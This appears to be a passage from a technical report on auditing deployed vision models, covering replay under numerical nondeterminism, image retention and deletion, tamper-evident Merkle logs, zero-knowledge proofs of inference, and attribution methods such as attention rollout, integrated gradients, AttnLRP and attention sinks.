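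Changing the hardware or the software can have the same effect. NVIDIA's documentation does not guarantee that cuDNN, its library of neural network routines, gives bit-for-bit identical results on different chip architectures, as *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) points out. Two further causes, described in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), are autotuning, in which the software picks among several algorithms for the same operation, and atomic operations, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Atomic operations can make two runs differ even on the same machine with identical settings. Frameworks such as PyTorch have a switch for deterministic behaviour, but according to *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper on verifiable inference, the switch covers only some operations.

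A log may record "FP32" when the arithmetic was considerably less precise. Modern NVIDIA GPUs typically run nominal 32-bit matrix multiplications in TF32, a format that keeps only 10 bits of each input's significant digits, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The record should therefore show whether TF32 was enabled.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) gives some idea of how large the numerical differences can be, based on measurements of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a passage of text). Changing the batch size moved individual numbers by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. Moving from an x86 processor to an ARM one changed the 32-bit results by about 0.0000002. With one kind of 8-bit arithmetic, the differences reached 0.03.

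The last figure is surprising, because 8-bit integers ought to make predictions easier to reproduce. Integer addition is exact in any order, so 8-bit models can give the same result whichever routine an ARM chip's software selects. The problem in *Signed but Steerable* came from *dynamic* quantisation, which uses the current batch to set the scale for converting values to integers. One user's image can then alter the scores of another's. To replay such a prediction exactly, the auditor would need every image in the batch, which is a strong reason not to use dynamic quantisation in a service that expects audits. Where the log lists "INT8", it should also record how the scale was set.

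### Exact matching, or a tolerance

An auditor can demand exact equality if the model, code and device stay fixed and the routines give the same result at every batch size, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. Results match across different chips only if software fixes the order of the operations. *Verde* (2025) introduces RepOps, a library that does this for common operations. *OPEN-1B* (2026) treats determinism on one machine and reproducibility on different hardware as separate properties, since the first does not imply the second.

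Exact replay may not require slowing a service down. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that outputs from two widely used language model engines could be recomputed bit for bit without the settings that reduce speed, provided that the record held the right information and the engine used no atomic operations. A software emulator also reproduced the results across several types of NVIDIA GPU. The rounding errors can then serve as evidence of which hardware and software produced an output. Cankaya tested language models, so a vision service would need its own trial before relying on this method.

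According to *DiFR*, auditors will probably still need a statistical comparison where services mix hardware and custom code. An auditor can set the tolerance by experiment. Suppose she replays 1,000 test images at several batch sizes, on the operator's machines and on her own, and no logit moves by more than 0.002. A tolerance of 0.005 leaves room for harmless rounding. She should then replay the same images with faults that matter, such as last month's weights, a crop shifted by one pixel, or an 8-bit copy of the model. If the 8-bit copy shifts some images' logits by only 0.004, she can't detect it from a single prediction on one of those images and has to compare the pattern of differences over many predictions.

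That last test is worth the effort because a provider may run a smaller or more heavily quantised model than the one it advertises. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists this among the risks of bought-in AI services. Cankaya points out more generally that an operator who wants to hide something can exploit any leeway the auditor allows.

A small difference can still flip a decision. If an X-ray alert has a threshold of 0.60 and the recorded score is 0.6001, a fall of 0.001 in the logit lowers the probability by about 0.00024, so the replay gives roughly 0.5999 and no alert. Because the scores match within tolerance, the auditor should count this as a successful replay and report that the score was very close to the threshold. Rounding can also reorder patches whose scores are nearly equal, so it is sensible to compute the trace at two batch sizes and treat patches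 that swap places as tied.

### Keeping images and deleting them

The image is the most useful item in the record and usually the most sensitive. A frame from an exam webcam may show the student's bedroom and her younger brother. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary for their purpose, and it gives people the right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Any minimum retention period for logs therefore only partly determines how long to keep an image.

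One workable compromise is to keep every image used in an adverse decision until the appeal period ends, along with a small random sample of the other images, so that auditors can also study pneumonias the model missed.

Operators sometimes try to protect privacy by altering the image. Blurring faces changes the input, so the replay no longer matches. Keeping only the 224-pixel crop works better, because it removes more than half of the scene, perhaps including the brother, and the prediction still replays exactly. But nobody can then establish what lay outside the crop. If the student says in her defence that a permitted calculator was in plain view at the edge of the frame, the part of the image that would support her has been discarded.

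To honour a deletion request, the operator first has to find the right images. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) studied the equivalent problem for training data, using 219,555 Wikipedia pages. Deleting whole datasets to remove one contributor's text destroyed up to 101 times as much as necessary, and an index linking each training record to its contributors reduced this to 1.3 times. The index has to be created while the contributors' identities are still known, because the system does not infer them later. A hospital can easily link each X-ray to a patient, but a street camera's operator usually doesn't know a passer-by's name, and searching the archive for her face would be a further intrusion on her privacy.

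If the log contains each image's hash and the images are stored separately, the operator can delete an image without changing any log entry. The audit report should then count the prediction made from that image as no longer replayable. Leaving it out could bias the findings, since people who ask for their images to be deleted may differ from those who don't.

### What the logs showed after the Tempe crash

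Investigators can use good records to explain a failure without tracing the prediction back to input tokens. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's logs. The logs held a label for the detected object, a predicted path and a time.

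| Seconds before impact | Logged label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around it |
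| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact. But each time the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system did register an emergency, a delay that Uber had added to reduce false alarms held back the braking for a second.

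Investigators could establish all of this from labels, times and knowledge of how the software worked. A trace would have addressed a narrower question, such as which sensor returns pushed the label towards "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds. That could help an engineer fix the classifier, but it would not have revealed the delay or the discarded history, which came after the classification. It also would not have covered the probable cause given by the NTSB, which was that the safety operator failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

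### Making the log hard to rewrite

Uber owned the Tempe logs and cooperated with the investigation. When an operator has a stronger motive to conceal what happened, an outsider needs assurance that nobody edited the log after the event.

The standard tool is a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Editing any record changes the root, so the operator can't alter a record unnoticed after publishing the root. To show that a record belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. For a million records, this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and reveals nothing readable about the other records.

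FG-Trac, which Chen and colleagues built to trace training data, keeps five logs: a table of pseudonyms for the people in the data, each sample's role (training, validation or test), the attention given to each type of data, the samples' influence scores, and a general list of training events. It gathers the logs into Merkle trees and puts each tree's root on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can rewrite. People with permission can retrieve their own entries and recompute the root.

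The overhead was slight on a small image classifier. Each pass through the training data took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31, and the logs filled about 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes. The overhead was larger for two models of brain-scan data, whose passes took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. Every recomputed root matched the published one.

FG-Trac would not help the student, however, because it writes no logs at prediction time, which is also why its prediction speed hardly changed. An operator could apply the same Merkle structure to prediction records, but would need to mix a secret value into the hash that produces each pseudonym. FG-Trac hashes a person's identifier directly, so if the identifier is an eight-digit hospital number, anybody with a laptop can hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes and find the patient.

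A Merkle tree also can't stop an operator from writing false entries or leaving entries out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against an operator who bypasses the logging before the root is published. A partial remedy is to give each affected person a receipt containing the hash of their record when the prediction is made. If the student has a receipt and the university's supplier can't produce a matching record in September, she can prove that a record is missing.

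### What an auditor can do with queries, gradients or weights

An auditor who can only send images and read the results can still measure the effect of removing each of 196 patches in turn. This takes 197 queries, one for the full image and one for each covered patch. She can see small drops in the scores if the service returns them, but if it returns only labels, she learns only which single patches change the label, and for many images none will. She also has to trust that the service still runs the model that made the original prediction. If the original logits were recorded, she can test this by resubmitting the image and comparing the output with them. Without them, she may be auditing a different model.

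Checking someone else's explanations through queries is harder still. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that consistency checks need many pairs of predictions and explanations for different inputs. An individual customer seldom has more than one such pair. The paper also cites theoretical work that found such audits hard in general.

With gradients, an auditor can measure how sensitive a logit is to every pixel using a single backward pass through the model. A provider could run this pass itself and return the gradients without releasing the weights. The auditor must then trust that the provider used the right model, and can check this only partly, by slightly changing a few patches and comparing the change in the logit with the gradient. Many providers will also hesitate to share gradients, because gradients make it easier to copy a model or design images that fool it.

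With the weights and the code, the auditor can run the replay herself and use any tracing method, including those that need the model's internal values. She still has to show that her files are the ones the service used to make the decision. A matching hash helps if the operator published it before the prediction, and it helps more if her logits match those in a tamper-evident log. For a high-stakes system, this level of access under a confidentiality agreement is the arrangement to ask for, because the auditor has to take the least on trust.

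### Proofs that an explanation came from the committed model

Providers often refuse to share weights, but they can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data in it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It can then attach to each result a proof that the result came from those weights.

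Yadav and colleagues extended this from predictions to explanations, and believe they were the first to do so. Their system proves that an explanation was computed correctly with LIME. LIME samples points around the input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, and the weights are the explanation. The proof covers the sampling, the model's prediction at every sampled point and the final fit. The customer and the provider each contribute a random number to the sampling, so neither can choose the points. Repeating the fit inside the proof would be slow, so the proof only shows that the submitted fit is within a small distance of the best one.

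For 300 sampled points, the proof took about 1.2 minutes to generate and 0.11 seconds to check, and was 10 kilobytes long. The neural networks had between 14 and 23 inputs and two layers of 16 units, which comes to fewer than 1,000 weights, compared with 86 million in ViT-Base.

The published work on image models proves predictions but not explanations of them. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) covers a small model that detects fake video, *ZKTorch* (2025) covers a range of standard models, and *TeleSparse* (2025) covers a small vision transformer. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) collects results from other systems, including two for VGG-16, an older convolutional network.

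| Model | Proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 16 units | One explanation | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | Yadav and colleagues |
| Small fake-video detector | One prediction | About 15 seconds | Under a second | *Towards Trustworthy AI* |
| VGG-16 | One prediction | 88 seconds or 2.2 seconds, depending on the system | Not given | *Toward Web 4.0* |
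| ResNet-50 | One prediction | 1.7 hours | 63 seconds | *ZKTorch* |
| Tiny-ViT, in 24 parts | One prediction | 14 minutes per part | 4 milliseconds per part | *TeleSparse* |

The systems ran on different machines, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Tiny-ViT is the closest to the deployed vision models this report covers. Proving it in one piece would take more than 10 terabytes of memory, so *TeleSparse* splits it into 24 parts. Even with half the weights set to zero, each part needed 357 gigabytes on average, and proving them one after another on a single machine takes nearly six hours.

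Proving an explanation multiplies that time by the number of model runs behind it. Removing 196 patches one at a time takes 197 runs, so at six hours per run, proving a single trace would occupy the machine for about seven weeks. At the 2.2 seconds reported for VGG-16, 197 runs would take about seven minutes. Sharing work between the runs might lower either figure.

Proofs are slow, and better engineering can only partly fix this. Xia and colleagues explain that a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the network, and that it uses whole-number arithmetic on very large numbers, which AI chips were not designed for. Proofs are getting faster, though. Their survey includes one company's claim to prove a language model of 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens a second on a single GPU, made in a blog post that was not peer reviewed. If that holds up, the seven-week estimate will soon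 be far too high. But *Beyond Training*, a 2026 review of tools for AI governance, rates proofs for the largest models as still requiring research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them.

The proof systems in these tests work with whole numbers, so the provider has to convert the model first, and the proof applies to the converted model. Conversion alone lowered Tiny-ViT's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 72.2% to 71.4%, and also removing half the weights lowered it to 70.7%. Unless the provider also uses the converted model to make its decisions, a valid proof can accompany an explanation of a prediction the live system never made.

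The proof also can't show that the image is the one the camera took, or that the explanation method is faithful to the model. Explanations from the audited party can mislead even when they are computed correctly.

Xia and colleagues describe methods that need less computation than proof systems but require the auditor to take something on trust. Secure hardware can attest to what it ran, if the auditor trusts the chip's maker. Several providers can run the same model and settle disagreements through a referee, which works if at least one provider is honest. Fingerprints of a model's internal activity take little computation but give only statistical assurance. For most vision services in 2026, an independent auditor with the weights, a published hash and a stored image will get a checkable trace sooner than with any proof system.

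## Tracing by following credit back through the model

An auditor who has the weights can replay a prediction and save every number the model computes on the way to its logits. Several methods use these numbers to work backwards from one logit to the input tokens. Most of them take one forward pass, which computes the output from the image, and one backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back to the image. This takes far less compute than covering the patches one at a time. However, each method assumes something about how credit moves through a layer, and an auditor can't tell from the heat map if that assumption is wrong.

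### Attention rollout

The simplest way to follow credit through several layers is to multiply their attention weights, a method that Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, called attention rollout. They treat the weight $A_{ij}$ as the fraction of token $i$'s new content that comes from token $j$. The residual connection also carries each token's old content forward, so they add the identity matrix $I$ and halve the sum, which keeps every row adding up to 1. If $A_L$ is the attention matrix of layer $L$, averaged over its heads, then

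$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Row $i$ of $R_L$ lists how much of each input token is contained in token $i$ after layer $L$. The trace is the class token's row after the last layer.

Suppose a tiny X-ray model has two layers and three tokens: the class token, a lung patch and the patch with the hospital's marker. It produces these attention weights:

| Layer and token being updated | Class | Lung | Marker |
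|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, lung | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, marker | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, class | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

(The other rows of layer 2 don't affect the class token's final vector.) Averaging with the identity matrix turns the last row into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These numbers then weight the three averaged rows of layer 1:

$$0.6\,(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1) + 0.3\,(0.05,\,0.55,\,0.4) + 0.1\,(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8) = (0.445,\;0.295,\;0.260)$$

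In the last layer, the class token gave the lung three times as much attention as the marker. Rollout gives them nearly equal credit because much of the lung token's content had already come from the marker. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes the same calculation as a sum over paths, which makes this easy to check. Of the marker's 0.26 credit, 0.06 passed through the class token, 0.12 through the lung token and 0.08 through the marker's own token. Another 0.445 sits on the class token and can't appear on a heat map because that token has no location in the image.

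Rollout doesn't use the model's logits. If the model scores both pneumonia and collapsed lung, rollout gives the same map for each, so it can't help an auditor who wants to know why the model chose one over the other. In the tests in *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), rollout's results were identical for the predicted class and the correct class, while most gradient-based methods gave different results for the two.

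Rollout assumes that tokens mix in proportion to their attention weights and that the residual connection matters exactly as much as the attention step. It ignores the MLPs and the size of the vectors that attention moves between tokens. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and ranked the words by the effect. Over 2,000 sentences, that ranking had a correlation of 0.29 with the class token's raw attention in the last layer, and 0.71 with rollout. Agreement was much worse on a larger sentiment classifier, where rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13, against 0.54 on the verb model. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because the method makes so many simplifying assumptions.

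Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the largest flow between the class token and each input. It agreed with the blanking test about as well as rollout did in the last layer, and better in the middle ones. But the number of steps it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. For ViT-Base, their formulas imply over 400,000 times as many steps as rollout, ignoring constants.

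### Gradients, at one point or along a path

Multiplying each pixel value by its gradient, the logit's sensitivity to that pixel, and adding up the products within a patch gives a trace called input × gradient:

$$A(p_i) = \sum_{j \in p_i} x_j \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_j}$$

The sum covers the 768 numbers in patch $p_i$. Unlike rollout, this method gives a result specific to the class $y$ and also works on convolutional networks. It assumes the logit changes linearly as the pixel values go from zero to their actual values.

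Because real models are nonlinear, input × gradient can miss evidence that the model uses. In the earlier dog example, the evidence was well above the cap, so neither patch would get any credit. Preprocessing also usually subtracts the average colour, so zero means an average grey, and a patch of exactly that grey gets a score of zero however much the model depends on it.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed the flat spots with integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, and adds up the gradients on the straight line from there to the real image:

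$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the dog example, the evidence at point $\alpha$ is $6\alpha$, which reaches the cap of 4 at $\alpha = 2/3$. The gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it. This gives the shares stated earlier, 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.7 for the head and 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.3 for the ear. Completeness here means that the scores always sum to $f_y(x) - f_y(x')$, the difference between the logits of the image and the baseline.

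A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points. With 20 points, 13 fall below the cap, so the head gets 2.6 and the ear 1.3, a total of 3.9. An auditor should always compare the total with the true difference, since the check takes little computation, and she can add points if the gap is large. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

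Choosing the baseline image $x'$ is difficult. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a black image for object recognition and recommends checking that the model's score for it is close to zero. But air is also black in a chest X-ray. Each pixel's credit is multiplied by $x_j - x'_j$, which is zero for black pixels. A collapsed lung appears as an unusually black area, so it would get almost no credit even if the diagnosis depended on it. A white baseline would have the same effect on a bright metal marker. An auditor can run both baselines and treat a patch's credit as unsettled if it depends on which one is used.

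Patch totals can also hide positive and negative pixel scores that offset each other. On a photograph of a retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them, which suggests that the model responds to the boundary. If a whole lesion fits in one patch, a score of +3 around the edge and −2 inside becomes +1. Pixel scores are therefore worth keeping even when the report lists only tokens.

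Integrated gradients is mathematically unique only under particular sets of axioms, and choosing those axioms is a judgment. This matters because a supplier may defend the method as the unique answer. The original paper argued that it was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to claims that the method is unique, and they give alternative sets of axioms that do single it out. Other methods can assign credit differently. If an output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

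### Making attention specific to a class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined the two approaches in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). Their method computes a relevance score for every attention weight, multiplies it by the gradient of the class score, removes negative products and accumulates the rest over the layers. A simpler version, which the same researchers published later, uses the attention weight itself in place of the relevance score:

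$$R_L = \Big(I + \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla_{A} f_y)^+ \odot A\big]\Big)\,R_{L-1}$$

The average runs over the heads, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative gradients to zero.

In the tiny X-ray model, the class token's last-layer attention was 0.6 to the lung and 0.2 to the marker. Suppose the gradients for "pneumonia" are 1 and 5. Multiplying attention by gradient gives the lung 0.6 and the marker 1.0. If the gradients for "collapsed lung" are 3 and −2, the lung gets 1.8 and the marker gets 0, because negative products are set to zero. The maps differ by class, but the second doesn't show that the marker counted *against* a collapsed lung. An auditor looking for evidence the model counted in a patient's favour needs a method with signed scores.

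One such method is CDAM, from Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*. It applies input × gradient to the token vectors $T_i$ that enter the last attention layer:

$$S_{i,y} = \sum_j T_{ij}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

The backward pass covers only the classifier and the last block, so it takes very little compute. Two variants average 50 such maps. One adds noise to the tokens, and the other moves them along a path from zero, as integrated gradients does with pixels. Both variants also repeat only the last block.

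This shortcut assumes that a token still describes its own patch when it reaches the last block. Brocki and colleagues state that CDAM explains the classifier and the final block but may not explain the whole model. If an early layer has copied the marker's content into the lung token, CDAM will credit the lung patch for that content.

CDAM can also trace a concept that the model has no label for. The user averages the model's output vectors for a few example images, then traces the similarity between this average and the output for a new image. An auditor could average the outputs for ten films with a metal marker and see which patches make another film resemble them. The ten films should come from several hospitals, because an average from one hospital may represent its scanner as much as its marker.

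### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons below that, and continues until it reaches the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the relevance in every layer should sum to the logit, a principle called conservation. Where a neuron adds up several terms, LRP gives each input a share proportional to its term. For example, if a neuron's value of 4 is the sum of 3 and 1, and its relevance is 8, the inputs get 6 and 2. An activation function that acts on one number at a time passes its relevance on unchanged.

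Attention is more difficult, because it multiplies weights by values and both depend on the image. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced rules for this case. The attention step computes each output number as $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$. AttnLRP gives every product its proportional share of the output's relevance, then splits that share equally between the weight and the value:

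$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

Suppose the lung has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value of 2, the marker has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 9, and the class token's own value is 0. Multiplying weight by value gives 1.2 for the lung and 1.8 for the marker, so the output is 3. Each token's share of the relevance is its product divided by the output. If the output holds 3 units of relevance, the marker gets 1.8 and the lung 1.2, although the lung has three times the attention. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

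The relevance of the weights then has to pass back through the softmax. If $x_i$ are the raw attention scores and $s_i$ the resulting weights, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_k R(s_k)\Big)$$

The subtraction accounts for the fact that the weights must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. For two scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has 1 unit of relevance, its score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second score gets nothing. The other 0.76 belongs to a constant term, because a softmax gives positive weights even when every score is zero. Relevance is therefore conserved only if the auditor counts such constants, and the patch scores alone may not add up exactly to the logit.

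The method needs one forward pass and one modified backward pass. According to *AttnLRP*, it takes about as much computation as a single ordinary backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows that this is because the procedure amounts to input × gradient with altered derivatives at a few kinds of layer. Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on both vision transformers and language models.

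LRP can give different traces for two networks that produce the same output for every input but compute it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with two small networks, for which integrated gradients gave identical traces. A provider who merges two layers to speed up a service might therefore change an LRP trace without changing the logits. For an audit, the traced network must therefore have the same structure as the one in the provider's report, as well as reproduce its logits in a replay.

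"LRP" in a report can refer to several versions of the method. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early versions for transformers left the MLP blocks out of the propagation, so an auditor should ask which rule the software applied to each type of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to avoid the need for new code for each architecture by applying rules to the elementary operations that a deep learning library records during the forward pass.

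### Following how tokens change

Rollout and its class-specific successors use attention weights but leave out how the layer transforms each token before adding it in. TokenTM, by Wu and colleagues, includes this transformation. It rewrites each attention head's output as a weighted sum of transformed tokens and multiplies each attention weight by two factors. One is the token's length after the transformation divided by its length before. The other is larger when the token still points in a similar direction, and is scaled to sum to 1 over all tokens. TokenTM also treats each MLP as a layer that transforms tokens without mixing them. It then multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does, and uses the gradient of the class probability to make the map specific to a class.

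Suppose the lung token shrinks to a fifth of its length and the marker token triples in length. Ignoring direction, TokenTM lowers the lung's attention from 0.6 to 0.12 and raises the marker's from 0.2 to 0.6. AttnLRP makes the same correction through the values. The direction factor is harder to justify. A layer may sharply change a token's direction because it has detected something in it, and TokenTM would then reduce that token's credit.

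Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the gradient instead and split it in two. Every layer in a vision transformer multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input, so they write it as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $B$ is constant. Its derivative has two parts:

$$D_XF = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

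The effective transformation and the full gradient differ for a layer that squares its input. Squaring can be written as $L(x)\,x$ with $L(x) = x$, so for an input of 3 the effective transformation is 3. Multiplying it by the input gives 9, the whole output. The full gradient is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the output, because the gradient also includes how $L(x)$ changes with $x$.

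DAVE keeps only the effective transformation, since the other part can change greatly when the image changes slightly. It repeats the calculation on 50 copies of the image, each slightly rotated and with a little noise added, then rotates the resulting maps back and averages them. Averaging removes the grid patterns caused by cutting the image into patches, on the assumption that these patterns stay in place when the image is rotated while genuine evidence moves with it.

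Both steps can hide a spurious cue. If the marker matters only because it makes the class token attend to another patch, DAVE discards the marker's influence and credits the other patch. AttnLRP would give the marker some credit through the attention weights. Rotations of up to 20 degrees either way move a corner of a 224-pixel image by as much as 55 pixels, partly out of the frame. If the model responds to the marker only in its usual corner, averaging over the rotations will weaken the signal the auditor is looking for.

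| Method | Passes for one trace | Specific to a class | Not defined for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | No | Networks without attention |
| Input × gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Steps with no derivative, such as discarding the lowest-ranked tokens |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Yes | The same |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Networks without attention |
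| CDAM | 1 forward, 1 backward through the last block | Yes | Networks without a final attention block |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | Yes | Any operation that has no rule |
| TokenTM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Networks without attention |
| DAVE | 50 of each, modified | Yes | Layers that don't fit the form $L(X)X + B$ |

Wróbel and colleagues list AttnLRP among the methods whose cost grows with a number of steps, which doesn't fit its own authors' description.

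The methods that multiply attention matrices also need one matrix per layer, all of the same size. If a model merges tokens partway through, the sizes no longer match, and these methods fail unless the operator has recorded which tokens were merged. Many services also compute attention with fast routines that never store the attention weights, so the auditor has to use a slower routine for the replay and check that the logits still match.

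### Attention sinks

A heat map of attention weights often has a few intense spots on blank background. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the tokens at these spots attention sinks in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. Attention sinks draw a disproportionate share of attention but carry little information about the task. A common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a token's attention has to go somewhere even when nothing is relevant, and the model learns during training to direct it to a few harmless tokens. In vision transformers, these are usually plain background patches.

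The survey's simple test flags a token if the total attention it receives exceeds the average by some factor, such as 1,000. A factor of 1,000 can't work on ViT-Base, because each of its 197 tokens gives out exactly 1 unit of attention per head. The average token therefore receives 1, and no token can receive more than 197. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, use a rule that fits images better, flagging a patch token if the class token attends to it at least as much as to itself in a middle or late layer chosen for the model.

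Lu and colleagues found two or three dominant attention sinks per image in the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. When they masked these, other tokens became sinks in a fairly consistent order. An auditor can leave sinks out of the attribution map, but masking them inside the model and rerunning it creates new sinks and changes the computation she wanted to trace.

Sinks in large vision models do more than absorb spare attention. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied tokens whose vectors are about ten times longer than usual. In the largest DINOv2 model, these tokens made up 2.37% of the patch tokens, or about six in an image of 256 patches. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, in patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Only the three largest DINOv2 models had them, but in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III even base-sized models did.

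To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens.

| Task for the linear model | Ordinary patch token | Long patch token |
|---|---|---|
| Name the token's position in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Rebuild the patch's pixels | Error of 18.4 | Error of 25.2 |
| Identify the type of aircraft | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

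A high-norm token from an empty patch of sky holds little information about that patch but much about the aircraft elsewhere in the image. "Vision Transformers Need Registers" interprets this as the model finding patches with redundant content and reusing their tokens to store information about the whole image. If the class token attends strongly to such a patch, it may be collecting information about the aircraft, and an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model relied on the sky.

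They added register tokens, which the model can use for this storage instead and discards at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though the experiments mostly used four. Models with registers did about as well as those without them, or slightly better, on classification, segmentation and depth estimation, and their attention maps were much cleaner.

### Clean maps in large models

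Lappe and Giese asked whether those cleaner maps also show where the output came from. Their test of the patch integration assumption, described earlier, suggests that the maps do in the two smaller DINOv2 models (21 million and 86 million parameters) but not in the two larger ones (300 million and 1.1 billion).

They also measured how the class token divides its last-layer attention. In the two smaller models most of it went to patches, and in the two larger ones registers took a greater share. The largest model varied a great deal from image to image, and for some images it almost ignored the patches. Attention alone doesn't settle the matter, however, since a heavily attended token can have a very short value vector. So they divided the attention output into its two sources:

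$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

The test described earlier kept only the first sum. The researchers also ran it with only the second. They compared each version with the full output across a large set of photographs, using centred kernel alignment, a score of how closely two sets of outputs agree on which images are similar. In the largest model, the register-only version matched the full output more closely.

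In a second test, they trained a classifier on the full output, with one example image for each of 1,000 classes, then gave it outputs made from patches alone or registers alone. In the two larger models, accuracy with patches alone was poor, so the information that separates classes was not coming from the patch tokens in that layer.

In one photograph, the largest model's attention map was clean, without the spots that DINOv2 produces when it has no registers. Lappe and Giese summed the patch features using the map's weights and compared the result with the layer's full output. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.0092. The map correctly showed which patches the class token attended to, but the weighted sum of their features was essentially unrelated to the output. Lappe and Giese chose this image as an illustration and acknowledge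 that not every image is this extreme. The classification test is better evidence that the problem is general in the larger models.

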